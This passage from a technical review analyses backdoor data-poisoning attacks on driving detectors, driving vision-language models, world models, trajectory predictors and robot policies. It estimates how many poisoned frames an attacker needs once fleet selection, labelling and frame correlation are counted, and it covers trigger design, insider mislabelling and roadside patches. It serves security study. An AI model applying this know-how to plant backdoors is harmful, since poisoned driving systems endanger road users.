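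Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing dataset sizes. They used the same 0.5% rate with poisoned data alone on VOC 2007 and on the COCO subset, which had more than ten times as many poisoned images. The attack succeeded 73% of the time on VOC and 70% on COCO. These similar results don't clearly support the fraction rule, because both runs lasted for 24,000 training steps. The detectors therefore trained on poisoned images about equally often, with more repetition in the smaller dataset. The two datasets also differ in difficulty.

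### Two boxes on one object

Duplicate boxes also inflate misclassification success rates on objects other than traffic signs and in detectors other than Faster R-CNN. Dunnett and colleagues measured the true detection rate, which is how often a detector under attack still detected the true class. When they tested BadDet on COCO, the attack success rate was 99% for all three detectors, but the true detection rate was 45% for Faster R-CNN, 58% for DINO and 76% for FCOS.

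On traffic signs, the results depended strongly on the detector. With the trigger in a fixed position, YOLOv5 still predicted the true class for only 3% of signs and DINO for 6%, compared with 34% for FCOS and 86% for Faster R-CNN. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to how training matches predictions to objects. When only one prediction is matched to a sign, the altered label corrects it strongly, but when several are matched, the correction is spread across them and one can keep the original class.

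The loss function matters too. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which gives little weight to examples the model already handles well, so it may do little to correct a small remaining score for the true class. YOLOv5 uses a loss that keeps penalising such scores, which may be why BadDet worked best with YOLOv5.

Wang and colleagues and *CIS-BA* report no true detection rates for their misclassification attacks, so some of their successes may have been harmless duplicates.

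Disappearance attacks have had a different measurement problem, because some researchers inferred success from a fall in mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, on images where every object carried the trigger. That score also falls if the detector draws extra boxes or misplaces them. In one test of an older attack on Faster R-CNN, Dunnett and colleagues found that only 44% of the objects had disappeared, even though the score had dropped to under 4%, which would suggest near-total success.

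### Whether poisoned data is enough

The same study provides the main evidence against attacks on detectors that need few poisoned frames. Dunnett and colleagues compared earlier attacks under common conditions and concluded that data poisoning alone is not enough to make objects disappear. Their triggers were blue squares about a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side. The next table gives their results for the simplest disappearance attack, which deletes the boxes of objects with the trigger. The sign results are for triggers in fixed positions.

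| Detector | COCO | Traffic signs, edited images | Traffic signs, physical triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCOS | 35% | 59% | 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40% | 4% | 1% |
| DINO | 97% | 94% | 70% |
| YOLOv5 | Not tested | 65% | 36% |

The results for three of the four detectors support the conclusion, but those for DINO contradict it. Deleting boxes made 97% of triggered objects in COCO and 94% of triggered traffic signs disappear, without any interference in training. On COCO, mean average precision on clean images fell from 50.4 to 38.0, which a developer would notice. On traffic signs it fell only from 59.3 to 56.3, which they might attribute to ordinary variation between training runs.

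Small differences in how the labels were changed also had a large effect on the success rate. An earlier version of the attack shrinks the boxes to zero size instead of deleting them. With DINO on traffic signs, it succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 94% for deletion. An attack can therefore fail because of how it changes the labels, not only because it poisons too few frames.

Raising the poisoning rate did not make the attack succeed on the other detectors. Deleting more boxes hid more signs but also reduced accuracy on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues describe 50 images as about 2% of the traffic-sign training data, which implies a set of about 2,500 images. Even a rate of 100% therefore meant at most about 2,500 poisoned images, fewer than half as many as the background patches needed in COCO.

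COCO is almost 50 times larger, yet the same attack at its usual rate hid only 35% of objects from FCOS and 40% from Faster R-CNN, so a shortage of poisoned images cannot be the whole explanation. For these designs, a small square trigger may not work with any practical number of deleted boxes.

Dunnett and colleagues suggest that the background is responsible. A detector makes a huge number of background predictions for every image, and a deleted box adds only a few more, so the correction from the triggered object is a tiny part of the total. This dilution happens inside each poisoned frame, so it raises the number of poisoned frames an attacker needs. By itself, it gives no reason to expect that number to grow when a developer adds clean frames elsewhere in the dataset.

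Dunnett and colleagues tested misclassification attacks on traffic signs with randomly placed triggers and found them effective only against DINO and YOLOv5, and only at poisoning rates above 50%. An attacker could never poison half of the frames in a fleet dataset. But half of this training set is only about 1,250 images, close to the number at which attack success leveled off in *CIS-BA*. The experiment can't show whether the attack needed most of the dataset or just over a thousand images.

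Dunnett and colleagues' own attack, BadDet+, is much more reliable, but it changes the training procedure as well as the data. It adds a penalty to the loss for every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object:

penalty = −ln(1 − σ(*z* − *τ*))

Here *z* is the box's score for the object's true class, *τ* is a threshold, and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is almost zero when *z* is well below *τ*. Above *τ*, the penalty rises steadily with *z*, so training pushes *z* down. The ordinary loss then moves the prediction towards the attacker's class or the background.

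With this penalty, the disappearance attack hid 93% to 98% of triggered signs from all four detectors when the trigger was in a fixed position. Adding the penalty requires control of the training code, and the main experiments also poisoned half of the images. BadDet+ therefore doesn't show how many images an attacker would need to poison if they could alter only the data. It does show that Faster R-CNN and FCOS can learn the backdoor, so their resistance to deleted boxes comes from how they train, not from a lack of capacity.

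### From edited images to real objects

Most of these counts come from tests on images with the trigger edited in. According to Dunnett and colleagues, Doan and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors with backdoors for digital triggers often respond poorly to physical versions of those triggers on traffic signs. Doan and colleagues proposed adding pictures of physical triggers to the training images. Dunnett and colleagues retested this method as a way to hide signs from detectors. With DINO, it hid 55% of signs with physical triggers, compared with 70% for deleting boxes. With YOLOv5, it hid 51%, compared with 36% for deleting boxes.

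BadDet+ was also less effective with physical triggers than with edited ones. Its success rate for disappearance fell from 94% to 60% with FCOS and from 98% to 85% with DINO. Misclassification was less affected. BadDet's success rate with YOLOv5 fell from 97% to 82%, although the detector still reported the true class on 22% of signs, up from 3% with edited triggers.

For lanes, Liao and colleagues trained a model only on edited images, then tested it on photographs of real cones taken on closed roads by day and night. The attack worked on 57% of 100 photographs, compared with about 74% of edited images. When they digitally added rain, blur or obstructions to the cone photographs, the success rate fell to between 45% and 49%. They also tested the model on 50 photographs of real mud, where the attack worked on 62%. With so few photographs, the difference between cones and mud could easily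 be chance.

Han and colleagues tested their cones on two real vehicles. One vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and drove into roadside trees. This shows the error can affect the steering, but they did not report how often this happened.

Motion blur can weaken a trigger seen from a moving camera. The scaled face trigger of Qian and colleagues hid 76% of people when moderate motion blur was added to the test images, but only 21% with strong blur. Training the detector on distorted versions of the trigger raised the strong-blur result to 34%. An attacker who can only supply data could include blurred triggers in the poisoned frames, but covering many distances, angles and lighting conditions would probably take more poisoned frames.

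The gap almost disappears if the training images already show the real trigger. The umbrellas in *CIS-BA* were ordinary objects in ordinary photographs, and the attack worked on 96% to 100% of frames in each of the six videos. These videos covered distances of up to 17 metres and light from indoor rooms to strong sun. In three further videos, with different people and umbrellas and changing positions, average success was at least 95%. An insider who relabels real recordings would have the same advantage over one who adds stickers digitally, because the fleet's cameras would have filmed the trigger as it looks on the road.

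## Driving models that predict or plan

A driving system also has to forecast how other road users will move and choose a path for the car. The models that do this train on samples covering several cameras or several seconds, so a poisoned sample is often more than one frame:

- A driving vision-language model answers questions about camera images. Its sample is a set of images, a question and an answer, and the attacker alters an image and rewrites the answer.
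- A video world model predicts the next frames of a recording. Its sample is a short clip, and the attacker makes the later frames contradict the earlier ones.
- A trajectory predictor usually works from the positions of vehicles instead of images. Its sample is the recent movement of the vehicles in a scene and the path that one of them then took. The trigger is a manoeuvre, such as another car braking.
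- A model that imitates a driver or robot operator outputs actions. Its sample can be a single frame and action or a whole demonstration. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on robots, replaces the entire action sequence in each poisoned demonstration and counts demonstrations in its poisoning rate.

### Answers that take too long

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to delay a model's decisions by making its answers longer. They used DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes. In each poisoned sample, they blended a faint reflection of an object into the front camera's image and put a long, irrelevant opening before the correct answer. One opening was a promise to tell a funny story, and the other was an instruction to the user to update the model. They counted an attack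 as successful if the model produced the opening.

The success rate of the attack on LLaMA-Adapter, a model with 7 billion parameters, rose steeply with the poisoning rate:

| Poisoning rate | Bicycle reflection | Car reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.87% | 0.68% |
| 10% | 24.04% (story), 42.91% (update) | 24.04% (story), 21.65% (update) |
| 15% | 62.71% | 50.81% |
| 20% | 70.92% | 61.15% |

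The published figures for the two openings match to two decimal places except at 10%, so each matching pair may come from a single run.

Liu and colleagues trained on 60% of DriveLM but don't give the number of samples. nuScenes has 40,000 annotated keyframes, so their training set had at most 24,000 different front-camera images. At most 1,200 of these were poisoned at a 5% rate and 4,800 at a 20% rate. The true numbers could be much lower if DriveLM covers only some of the keyframes. Several questions can share one image, so the number of poisoned samples could be higher than the number of poisoned images.

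The trigger probably explains part of the high requirement. The strength of the reflection varied from image to image, and real reflections from glass and wet roads may act as partial counterexamples. Training also lasted only five epochs at a low learning rate, and Souly and colleagues found that low learning rates raise the number of poisoned examples needed in language models. The success rate also depended heavily on the choice of reflection and opening, ranging from 0% to 46% for a second model, Qwen2-VL, at a poisoning rate of 10%.

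Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, also used DriveLM, but combined two triggers: graffiti on a wall in the image and a question in Chinese instead of English. For the smaller of their two models, the results were:

| Trigger | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graffiti and Chinese question | 75% | 85% | 100% |
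| Chinese question only | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Graffiti only | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Small image patch | 20% | 25% | 40% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests only about 20 test inputs, so small differences mean little. But the language of the questions clearly accounted for most of the effect. Someone who paints a wall can't change the language used inside the car, so the graffiti-only results are the ones that apply to a roadside attack. On the larger model, graffiti alone reached only 20% at the highest poisoning rate.

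Clean counterexamples could explain this, since city streets contain real graffiti while DriveLM's questions are in English. They don't explain why the artificial patch also did badly. Wang and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen during training, and they suggest that the encoder suppresses small local patterns. If so, fine-tuning only the later parts of a model may make visual triggers harder to plant.

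### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked VaViM, a video world model whose internal representation of the future guides a separate module that plans the car's path. Each training sample was a window of eight front-camera frames from nuScenes, four as context and four as the future to predict. The attackers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the context frames and left the future frames unchanged. The model therefore learned that this rider disappears and the road is clear.

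They fine-tuned on 28,130 windows. With the rider in all four context frames, the results were:

| Model | Rider missing from predicted future | Planner fails to slow or yield | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean fine-tuning | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The planning module was trained only on correct trajectories, so the attack affected it through the world model. These tests compared predicted paths with safe ones, without driving a car in a simulator or on a road.

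In four different units, the poison counts were:

| Unit | 2.5% setting | 5% setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate insertions of the rider | About 186 | About 375 |
| Edited frames | 744 | 1,500 |
| Training windows with the rider | 1,268 | 2,613 |
| Poisoned windows used per epoch | 853 | 1,707 |

The first row is inferred from the paper, which describes each insertion as four frames long. This fits the third row, because a four-frame insertion overlaps the context of seven windows if the windows start one frame apart. Those seven windows show the same rider in the same street, so the effective number of poisoned examples is probably closer to a few hundred than to the thousands of windows.

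Two control triggers tested how specific the backdoor was. In the model with 5% poisoning, the yellow rider activated it 92.5% of the time, compared with 34.2% for a rider in blue and 39.9% for a yellow bicycle. The model had learned the combination of colour and rider fairly well, but similar objects still activated the backdoor quite often. A developer might notice the backdoor if ordinary cyclists began to disappear from forecasts.

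An attacker has to edit the recordings to plant this backdoor. Riding past a fleet's cameras would not work, because a real rider stays visible in the following frames.

### Trajectory prediction

Two groups attacked trajectory predictors in 2023. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) altered one car's past movement, gave the car a false future path and bent the lanes on the map so that the path looked correct. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the prediction error by more than a metre, roughly the margin a car has within its lane.

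Their main dataset, Argoverse, has about 206,000 training sequences. With 5% poisoned, or about 10,300 sequences, the attack succeeded 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. With 50% poisoned, or about 103,000, it succeeded 87% to 98% of the time. Poisoning ten times as many sequences added little, and they tested nothing below 5%, so the minimum could be far lower. Choosing which sequences to poison helped more than poisoning more of them. At 5%, choosing the sequences raised success on one model from 71% to 89%, which random selection matched only at 50%.

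*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) tested a backdoor using 32,186 training samples from nuScenes. The trigger was a nearby car braking in a particular position, which was meant to make the model predict that the target car would brake too. With 5% of the samples poisoned, or about 1,609, the model's predictions averaged 6.7 metres from the true path when the trigger was present, compared with 3.5 metres for the clean model.

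The weaker triggers tested by Messaoud and colleagues give direct evidence that clean counterexamples matter. When the trigger was a car 25 metres ahead or behind, predictions still missed the attacker's path by more than five metres on average, even with 10% of samples poisoned (about 3,200). The researchers attribute this to ordinary traffic, in which cars often occupy those positions and nothing unusual follows. A rare pattern of slowing, accelerating and slowing again worked better as a trigger than ordinary braking.

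### Continuous outputs

A classifier has to choose one label, but a trajectory can be partly wrong. Suppose a model can't distinguish poisoned samples from clean counterexamples, and a share *S* of them carries the attacker's path. If training minimises the squared error, the best prediction is the average:

prediction = *S* × attacker's path + (1 − *S*) × correct path

If the two paths end one lane (3.7 metres) apart, a share of 27% moves the prediction by a metre. A classifier with the same share would still give the correct label. To move the prediction by 90% of the lane width, the attacker needs a share of 90%, which takes about 24 times as many poisoned samples for the same number of counterexamples. The number of poisoned samples needed therefore depends on whether the attacker wants a dangerous error or a particular path.

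This calculation doesn't apply to every model. A model trained on absolute error tends to predict the majority path instead of the average, and a model that predicts several possible paths can include the attacker's as one of them. Messaoud and colleagues found that a model predicting five paths learned the backdoor about as well as one predicting a single path.

The path the attacker wants the car to follow also has to fit the scene. A car braking from 50 km/h on a bend takes a different path from one braking from 20 km/h on a straight road, so the model must learn how the response varies with speed and road shape. Even when every training sample was poisoned, Messaoud and colleagues' model missed the intended braking path by more than two metres. Adding poisoned samples might help if they were varied, but probably not if they repeated the same scene.

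### Behaviour that spans time

Poisoning a small share of frames can be enough to cause one wrong action. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a simple car-racing game by imitating an expert, choosing one of five actions for each frame. They put a small red square on 5% of the frames in which the expert accelerated, or 2.31% of all frames, and left the actions unchanged. The square then made the model accelerate about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned model. They don't state the size of the dataset, so the number of poisoned frames can't be calculated.

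Whether that action caused harm depended on when the trigger appeared. Showing the square at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795. Showing it when the model had high confidence in a different action lowered the score to −4,732. An attacker can't time a fixed sticker this way, but could place it before a sharp bend.

A planned manoeuvre is harder because every stage has to work. If a manoeuvre has five stages and each succeeds independently 90% of the time, the whole manoeuvre succeeds only 59% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires each stage to succeed about 98% of the time.

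Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, observed this problem in robot arms run by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. They replaced 5 of 500 demonstrations with ones in which the robot ignored its instruction, picked up a trigger object and put it on a plate. Two earlier attacks, which mix clean and poisoned data in ordinary training, made one model fail its original task in 87% and 94% of trials, but completed the attacker's task in only 15% and 8%. The arm nearly always approached the trigger object, but usually failed later, while carrying, releasing or placing it.

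Huang and colleagues' own method completed the attacker's task 86.4% of the time with the same five demonstrations. It optimised the trigger's texture, size and position, and trained separate sets of weights on clean and poisoned data, which requires control of the training process. Most of the gain came from the optimised trigger, which achieved 68.8% success even when clean and poisoned data updated the same weights.

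Five poisoned demonstrations is an unusually low count, but each one contains many frames and actions. Training in the two earlier attacks ran for 50,000 steps on batches of eight. If 1% of those training examples were poisoned, the model processed about 4,000 poisoned examples, all from five recordings. With eight poisoned demonstrations among 808, Huang and colleagues' method made a real robot arm complete the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and disrupted the original task in 72.

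The gap between disruption and completion is the best evidence that a complex driving manoeuvre would need more poisoned data than a simple mistake. It is consistent with the threshold of 750 examples that Pallakonda and colleagues found for a hidden command in language-model agents. But a robot can also fail a trial by dropping a cup, so some of the gap reflects the difficulty of the task.

### Whether the high rates are necessary

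The published rates for these models are much higher than those for language models, but most of the datasets are small:

| Attack | Unit | Training samples | Lowest poisoning rate | Poisoned samples | Result at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers, Liu and colleagues | Front-camera image | At most 24,000 | 5% | At most 1,200 | 1–3% success |
| Vanishing rider, Shuai and colleagues | Eight-frame window | 28,130 | 2.5% | 853 per epoch | 86% success |
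| False path, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Traffic sequence | 206,000 | 5% | 10,300 | 80–91% success |
| False braking, Messaoud and colleagues | Traffic sequence | 32,186 | 5% | 1,609 | Error of 6.7 m |
| Robot task, Huang and colleagues | Demonstration | 500 | 1% | 5 | 8–15% success with ordinary training |

Convention explains some of the rates. Messaoud and colleagues chose 5% to 30% because those rates were customary in backdoor research. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a comparison of attacks on robot models, uses 20% for most attacks but keeps two earlier ones at their original 2%. In three of the five rows, the lowest rate tested already had a large effect, so those experiments don't show that the attack needs that much poison.

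The reflection attack is the main exception. It failed at a 5% poisoning rate and needed 15% or more to succeed most of the time. Even this result doesn't show whether the attack needs a certain fraction of the dataset or a certain number of images, perhaps a few thousand.

None of these experiments kept the number of poisoned samples fixed while adding clean ones. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used two datasets of different sizes, and the attack succeeded somewhat less often on nuScenes, with about 1,600 poisoned sequences, than on Argoverse, with 10,300. The models and forecast lengths also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned sequences.

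*BadDreamer* would be a good starting point for a direct test. At the 5% setting, its batches of 64 windows contained about three poisoned windows on average, a much higher density than a few hundred would produce in a fleet dataset. VaViM's original training included OpenDV, a large collection of front-camera driving videos. An experimenter could keep the same 375 or so insertions, add clean OpenDV clips in stages, train for the same number of epochs each time, and check whether the rider still vanishes.

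## From recorded fleet frames to frames that count in training

All of these experiments started with the poisoned frames already in the training set. Most frames that a fleet records never enter the training set, so an attacker who depends on the developer to select frames containing the trigger may need the fleet to record many more of them than the backdoor requires in training. How many more depends on how much the fleet records, how the developer selects frames and how the selected frames are labeled.

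### Miles, hours and frames

Companies report their driving data in miles driven, hours recorded, or frames, which are hard to compare. A "frame" can mean one image or all the images a car's cameras captured at one instant. In the table below, a "moment" is one such instant, however many cameras the car has.

The clips Caesar and colleagues chose for nuScenes total less than six hours of driving. Weights & Biases' *The nuScenes Dataset* lists 28,130 labelled keyframes for training, 6,019 for validation and 6,008 for testing. The model doesn't learn from poisoned keyframes in the validation or test set. Waymo, the robotaxi company, publishes separate datasets for perception, motion forecasting and end-to-end driving, in which one model turns camera images into a path. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers an open dataset from 25 countries, and its *Which AV platforms are most commonly recommended* (2026)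 puts the training data for its Alpamayo 1.5 driving model at 80,000 hours of video.

| Dataset | Clips of 20 seconds | Hours | Moments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | 1,000 | 5.6 | 40,000 labelled, 28,130 of them for training |
| Waymo, perception | 2,030 | 11 | 390,000 |
| Waymo, end-to-end driving | 5,000 | 28 | 1 million (estimate) |
| Waymo, motion | 103,354 | 574 | Over 20 million |
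| NVIDIA, open dataset | 310,895 | 1,727 | 62 million (estimate) |
| NVIDIA, training of Alpamayo 1.5 | Not given | 80,000 | 2.9 billion (estimate) |

The estimates assume ten moments a second. Only the Alpamayo row describes what a particular driving model trained on, and its number of moments is uncertain. If NVIDIA used two moments a second, 80,000 hours would contain about 580 million moments. Waymo says its public datasets are only a fraction of the data it uses to train its own driving system.

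Fleet operators mostly publish miles driven, which don't measure training data. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (December 2026) puts Waymo's total at over 200 million autonomous miles. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours, or 240 billion moments at ten per second. Tesla counts over three million of its cars in the United States, and their owners drive them manually for more than 30 billion miles a year. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that Tesla's supervised self-driving software passed 10 billion miles that year.

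In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), came closer to describing what the cameras film. He spoke of 500 years of driving, which Teslarati reports as the fleet's daily output. That is about 4.4 million hours, or half an hour for each of the 8.5 million cars Tesla had delivered by then, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). At ten moments a second, that is roughly 160 billion moments a day, and the fleet would pass NVIDIA's 80,000 hours in under half an hour. Elluswamy said Tesla could never store this much, so it keeps a selection, but he did not say how large.

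### What happens to a frame on the way

An exposure is one use of a poisoned frame in training. For recorded frames that show the trigger and end up with the attacker's label, the expected number is

exposures = recorded frames × share selected × sampling weight × epochs

The share selected is the fraction of those frames that reach the training set. The sampling weight is how often training draws such a frame compared with an average one, so it equals 1 if the developer samples all frames equally.

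Data preparation can remove a trigger before anyone labels the frame. In *nuScenes Revisited*, Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) describe cropping the top quarter off every nuScenes camera image, which could remove a sticker on a high sign close to the car. They discarded the whole scene if the cameras and the laser scanner were out of sync, then kept one in every six images as keyframes.

They also blurred faces and number plates, using a system that erred toward blurring too much. It would probably have blurred a printed face, like the trigger that Qian and colleagues used to hide people from a detector. A company that never publishes its recordings may not blur anything. Waymo's motion dataset replaces the camera images with embeddings, so a sticker survives there only if the embedding preserves it.

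How much this matters to an attacker depends on where the poison enters. Altered recordings that arrive from the cars have to pass every step. An insider who changes labels after selection works with frames that have already passed, so they need to alter only as many as the backdoor requires in training.

### Even sampling brings the fraction rule back

Suppose a fleet records 10 billion frames and the developer draws 10 million of them evenly for training, or one in every 1,000. If training follows the count rule and a backdoor takes 250 poisoned frames, an attacker who acts before the selection must poison 250,000 recorded frames.

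If the fleet records 100 billion frames and the developer still trains on 10 million, the attacker needs to poison 2.5 million recorded frames. That is 0.0025% of the recordings, the same fraction as before, so the requirement follows the fraction rule even though training has not changed. If the developer also enlarges the training set tenfold, it still selects one in 1,000 recorded frames, and 250,000 poisoned recordings are still enough. The protection comes from leaving frames out of training, so a company that trains on everything it records gets none.

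With 250,000 frames, the attacker has only about a 50% chance of having at least 250 selected, because the number selected varies by about 16 either way. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs roughly 277,000 frames.

These numbers are large but not impossible to reach on the road. For example, a disappearance attack that works with honest labels could use a patch on a roadside wall. If the patch stays in view for 8 seconds at ten frames a second, each passing car records 80 frames, so 250,000 frames take 3,125 passes. If 100 of the fleet's cars pass the wall once a day, this takes about a month.

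A fleet of Tesla's size would make the same attack much slower. Its cameras film 160 billion moments a day, or about 58 trillion a year. If the developer drew a billion of those evenly, it would select about one in 58,000, and the attacker would need some 180,000 passes, or nearly five years on the same road. The background patches in *Attacking by Aligning* needed thousands of images instead of 250, so an attack using them would need proportionally more passes.

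### Selection for rare scenes

Developers have good reason not to sample fleet recordings evenly, because a random sample is mostly boring highway footage, as Elluswamy points out. Tesla picks recordings with explicit rules, with small neural networks that detect particular scenarios, and by comparing the driving model's predictions with what then happened. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a database of rare situations that the company keeps enlarging. Waymo mined its motion dataset for interactions such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns.

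Fong and colleagues give proportions for nuImages, a companion to nuScenes with 93,000 labelled images. They chose about 75% of the images because a detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on rare classes, bad weather and night-time. They sampled the other 25% uniformly to keep the dataset representative.

Suppose 1% of the 10 billion recorded frames in the central example count as difficult. Under this split, the developer takes 7.5 million frames from these 100 million and 2.5 million from the whole 10 billion. The attacker then needs about 300 times as many triggered frames in the recorded data if they look ordinary as if they count as difficult.

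| Selection | Share of triggered frames selected | Recorded frames needed for 250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even draw | 0.1% | 250,000 |
| 75/25 split, triggered frames look ordinary | 0.025% | 1 million |
| 75/25 split, triggered frames look difficult | 7.5% | 3,300 |
| A rule that keeps every such frame | 100% | 250 |

If the developer keeps every frame of the relevant kind, the size of the archive stops mattering and the count rule applies to recorded frames as well as those used in training. An attacker therefore gains from a trigger that lowers the current model's confidence. A small yellow note probably wouldn't get a frame flagged, because the detector would still recognise the stop sign with confidence, but a cone lying on its side in the next lane might.

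A sticker's location can also get it into a dataset. Waymo selected data based on how vehicles moved, so a sticker would not have affected the selection, but one at a junction with many unprotected turns would have entered the dataset along with the turns.

Even after a search has found likely scenes, only a small share of them may enter the dataset. *Update dataset card + docs for schema 2.0.0 (0.6.x) accuracy*, by grossanchez, describes a driving dataset under an NVIDIA licence that started from 1,000 seeds, expanded to about 30,000 candidates and ended with 1,000 annotated records. On average, a candidate had about a one in 30 chance of being included.

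Selecting unusual frames doesn't necessarily raise the attacker's share of the frames that show the trigger. A rule that keeps frames with toppled cones also keeps the correctly labelled ones, which are clean counterexamples. Tesla's comparison of predictions with outcomes could work against a backdoor already in the model. If the model predicts driving through a marked stop sign and the human driver stops, the mismatch flags the recording, and the developer gains a frame with the trigger and the correct outcome. This only happens if the trigger appears in front of a fleet car while a person is driving and the model is running in the background, so an attacker who saves the trigger for one occasion would avoid it.

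After selection, the developer may also sample rare scenes more often during training. With a sampling weight of 10, 250 poisoned frames in such scenes produce 7,500 exposures over three epochs, not far below the 9,000 in Carlini and Terzis's CLIP backdoor. The weight also makes poisoned frames appear closer together in training. In a training set of 10 million frames with batches of 100, about one batch in 400 contains a poisoned frame at a weight of 1, and about one in 40 at a weight of 10. The language-model results suggest that whether a weak attack works can depend on this spacing.

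### Where the label comes from

Most attacks need a wrong label as well as the trigger, and a labeling pipeline that hasn't been tampered with rarely produces one. Someone who only put yellow notes on hundreds of stop signs would add correctly labeled counterexamples, which make the backdoor harder to plant. The patch on the wall is an exception because it works with correct labels.

The way annotators work can let an insider mislabel many frames with little effort. Fong and colleagues explain that in nuScenes, annotators follow each object through the whole scene, software fills in some of the boxes between the ones they draw, and the object's class stays the same throughout. One wrong class can therefore affect up to 40 keyframes in a 20-second scene, and seven wrong classes could affect more than 250. Correcting an object's class once would also fix every affected keyframe. The labelling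 firm Scale AI and the nuScenes team both ran checks, and the team examined the class of every tracked object.

Models produce some of the labels in driving datasets. The boxes in Waymo's motion dataset come from a detector that Waymo trained on its perception dataset, which has about a fiftieth as many clips. If a labelling model had a backdoor, it would put the attacker's label on every recording that showed the trigger, so the number of poisoned frames would grow with the amount of footage. A few hundred poisoned frames in a small hand-labelled dataset could then lead to many thousands in a large one. The risk for Waymo's motion dataset looks small because its labelling model works on laser scans, in which a flat sticker barely shows up.

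End-to-end driving models mostly train without annotators. In Waymo's end-to-end dataset, the training target is the path the car took over the next five seconds. Tesla's network learns to output steering and acceleration. If drivers stop at a stop sign with a sticker on it, the recordings teach the model to stop there, however many cars film it. A sticker on its own therefore produces no poisoned frames in this kind of training.

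The training target is wrong only if the recorded driving is wrong, for example if someone in a fleet car brakes for a harmless object every time it appears. Selecting recordings by prediction error would tend to pick these up, because the braking is unexpected. But each braking event takes a separate drive, and a developer can filter out bad driving before training. Elluswamy hints at such filtering when he says that Tesla's simulator, a model that generates artificial camera footage, can learn from any kind of driving, even if it isn't optimal.

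### Eighty frames of one sticker

The 80 frames that a car records in 8 seconds are near-copies, which show the same street in the same light, mostly with the same traffic around it. Survey statisticians have a formula for the equivalent problem of interviewing many people from one household, and it gives a rough idea of the effective poison count:

effective count = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *κ*)

Here *m* is the number of frames and *κ* (kappa) is the average correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated frames to 1 for identical ones.

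| Correlation (*κ*) | Effective count of 80 frames | Effective count of 250 frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Unless *κ* is zero, the effective count levels off at 1/*κ*, so more frames of the same street soon add almost nothing. But the formula describes the precision of an average, which is different from training a network. Repeated gradient steps on one frame can still strengthen a trigger after the frame stops providing new information, so the table is best read as a pessimistic case for the attacker.

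The sampling method affects the effective count even when the expected poison count stays the same. In the central example, 3,125 cars passed the patch and the developer kept one frame in 1,000. If the developer draws frames individually, the 250 or so selected come from about 240 different passes, with different weather, light and traffic. If the developer draws whole 8-second clips, the expected 250 frames come from only about three passes, and there is a 4% chance that the sample contains no poisoned frames.

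Dataset builders try to avoid near-copies for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Fong and colleagues decided not to draw two-dimensional boxes on the 1.4 million nuScenes images because the result would have been highly redundant. They instead built nuImages from nearly 500 driving logs, compared with 83 for nuScenes. nuImages has under 190 labelled images per log, while the nuScenes keyframes average about 2,900. An attacker limited to one location gets fewer frames into a dataset like nuImages, but those frames differ more from one another.

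Models that predict motion need continuous recordings, so their datasets keep the overlap. Waymo cuts its 20-second motion segments into nine-second windows with varying overlap, each with one second of history and eight seconds of future. If the windows started one second apart, a moment in the middle of a segment would appear in nine of them. Counting each window as a sample would then turn one poisoned event into nine poisoned samples, much as in *BadDreamer*.

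The trigger also appears larger in each successive near-copy as the car approaches. A nuScenes front camera spreads a 70-degree view over 1,600 pixels. At that resolution, a Post-it note 7.6 centimetres wide spans four pixels only when the car is within about 22 metres. Carlini and Terzis's patches began to work at four pixels wide, although their images and models were different. A car at 50 km/h covers 22 metres in 1.6 seconds, so only about 16 of the 80 frames would show the note at least four pixels wide. At two keyframes a second, the number falls to three.

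If an insider has given the whole track the wrong class, the more distant frames show what looks like an ordinary stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign. These frames don't train the model to respond to the note, and they work slightly against the attacker by training it to misread plain stop signs too. A larger trigger avoids most of this loss. By the same calculation, one 30 centimetres wide would be four pixels wide at 86 metres.

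Frames from one street create a further problem for the attacker, since the model can associate the wrong label with the shopfront behind the sign instead of with the note. Ordinary fleet footage of the same junction from before the note went up can remove that ambiguity, because the correctly labelled frames rule out the shopfront and leave the note as the best explanation. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with names in their number lists. If the same happens with driving data, a busy location with plenty of clean footage would help the attacker.

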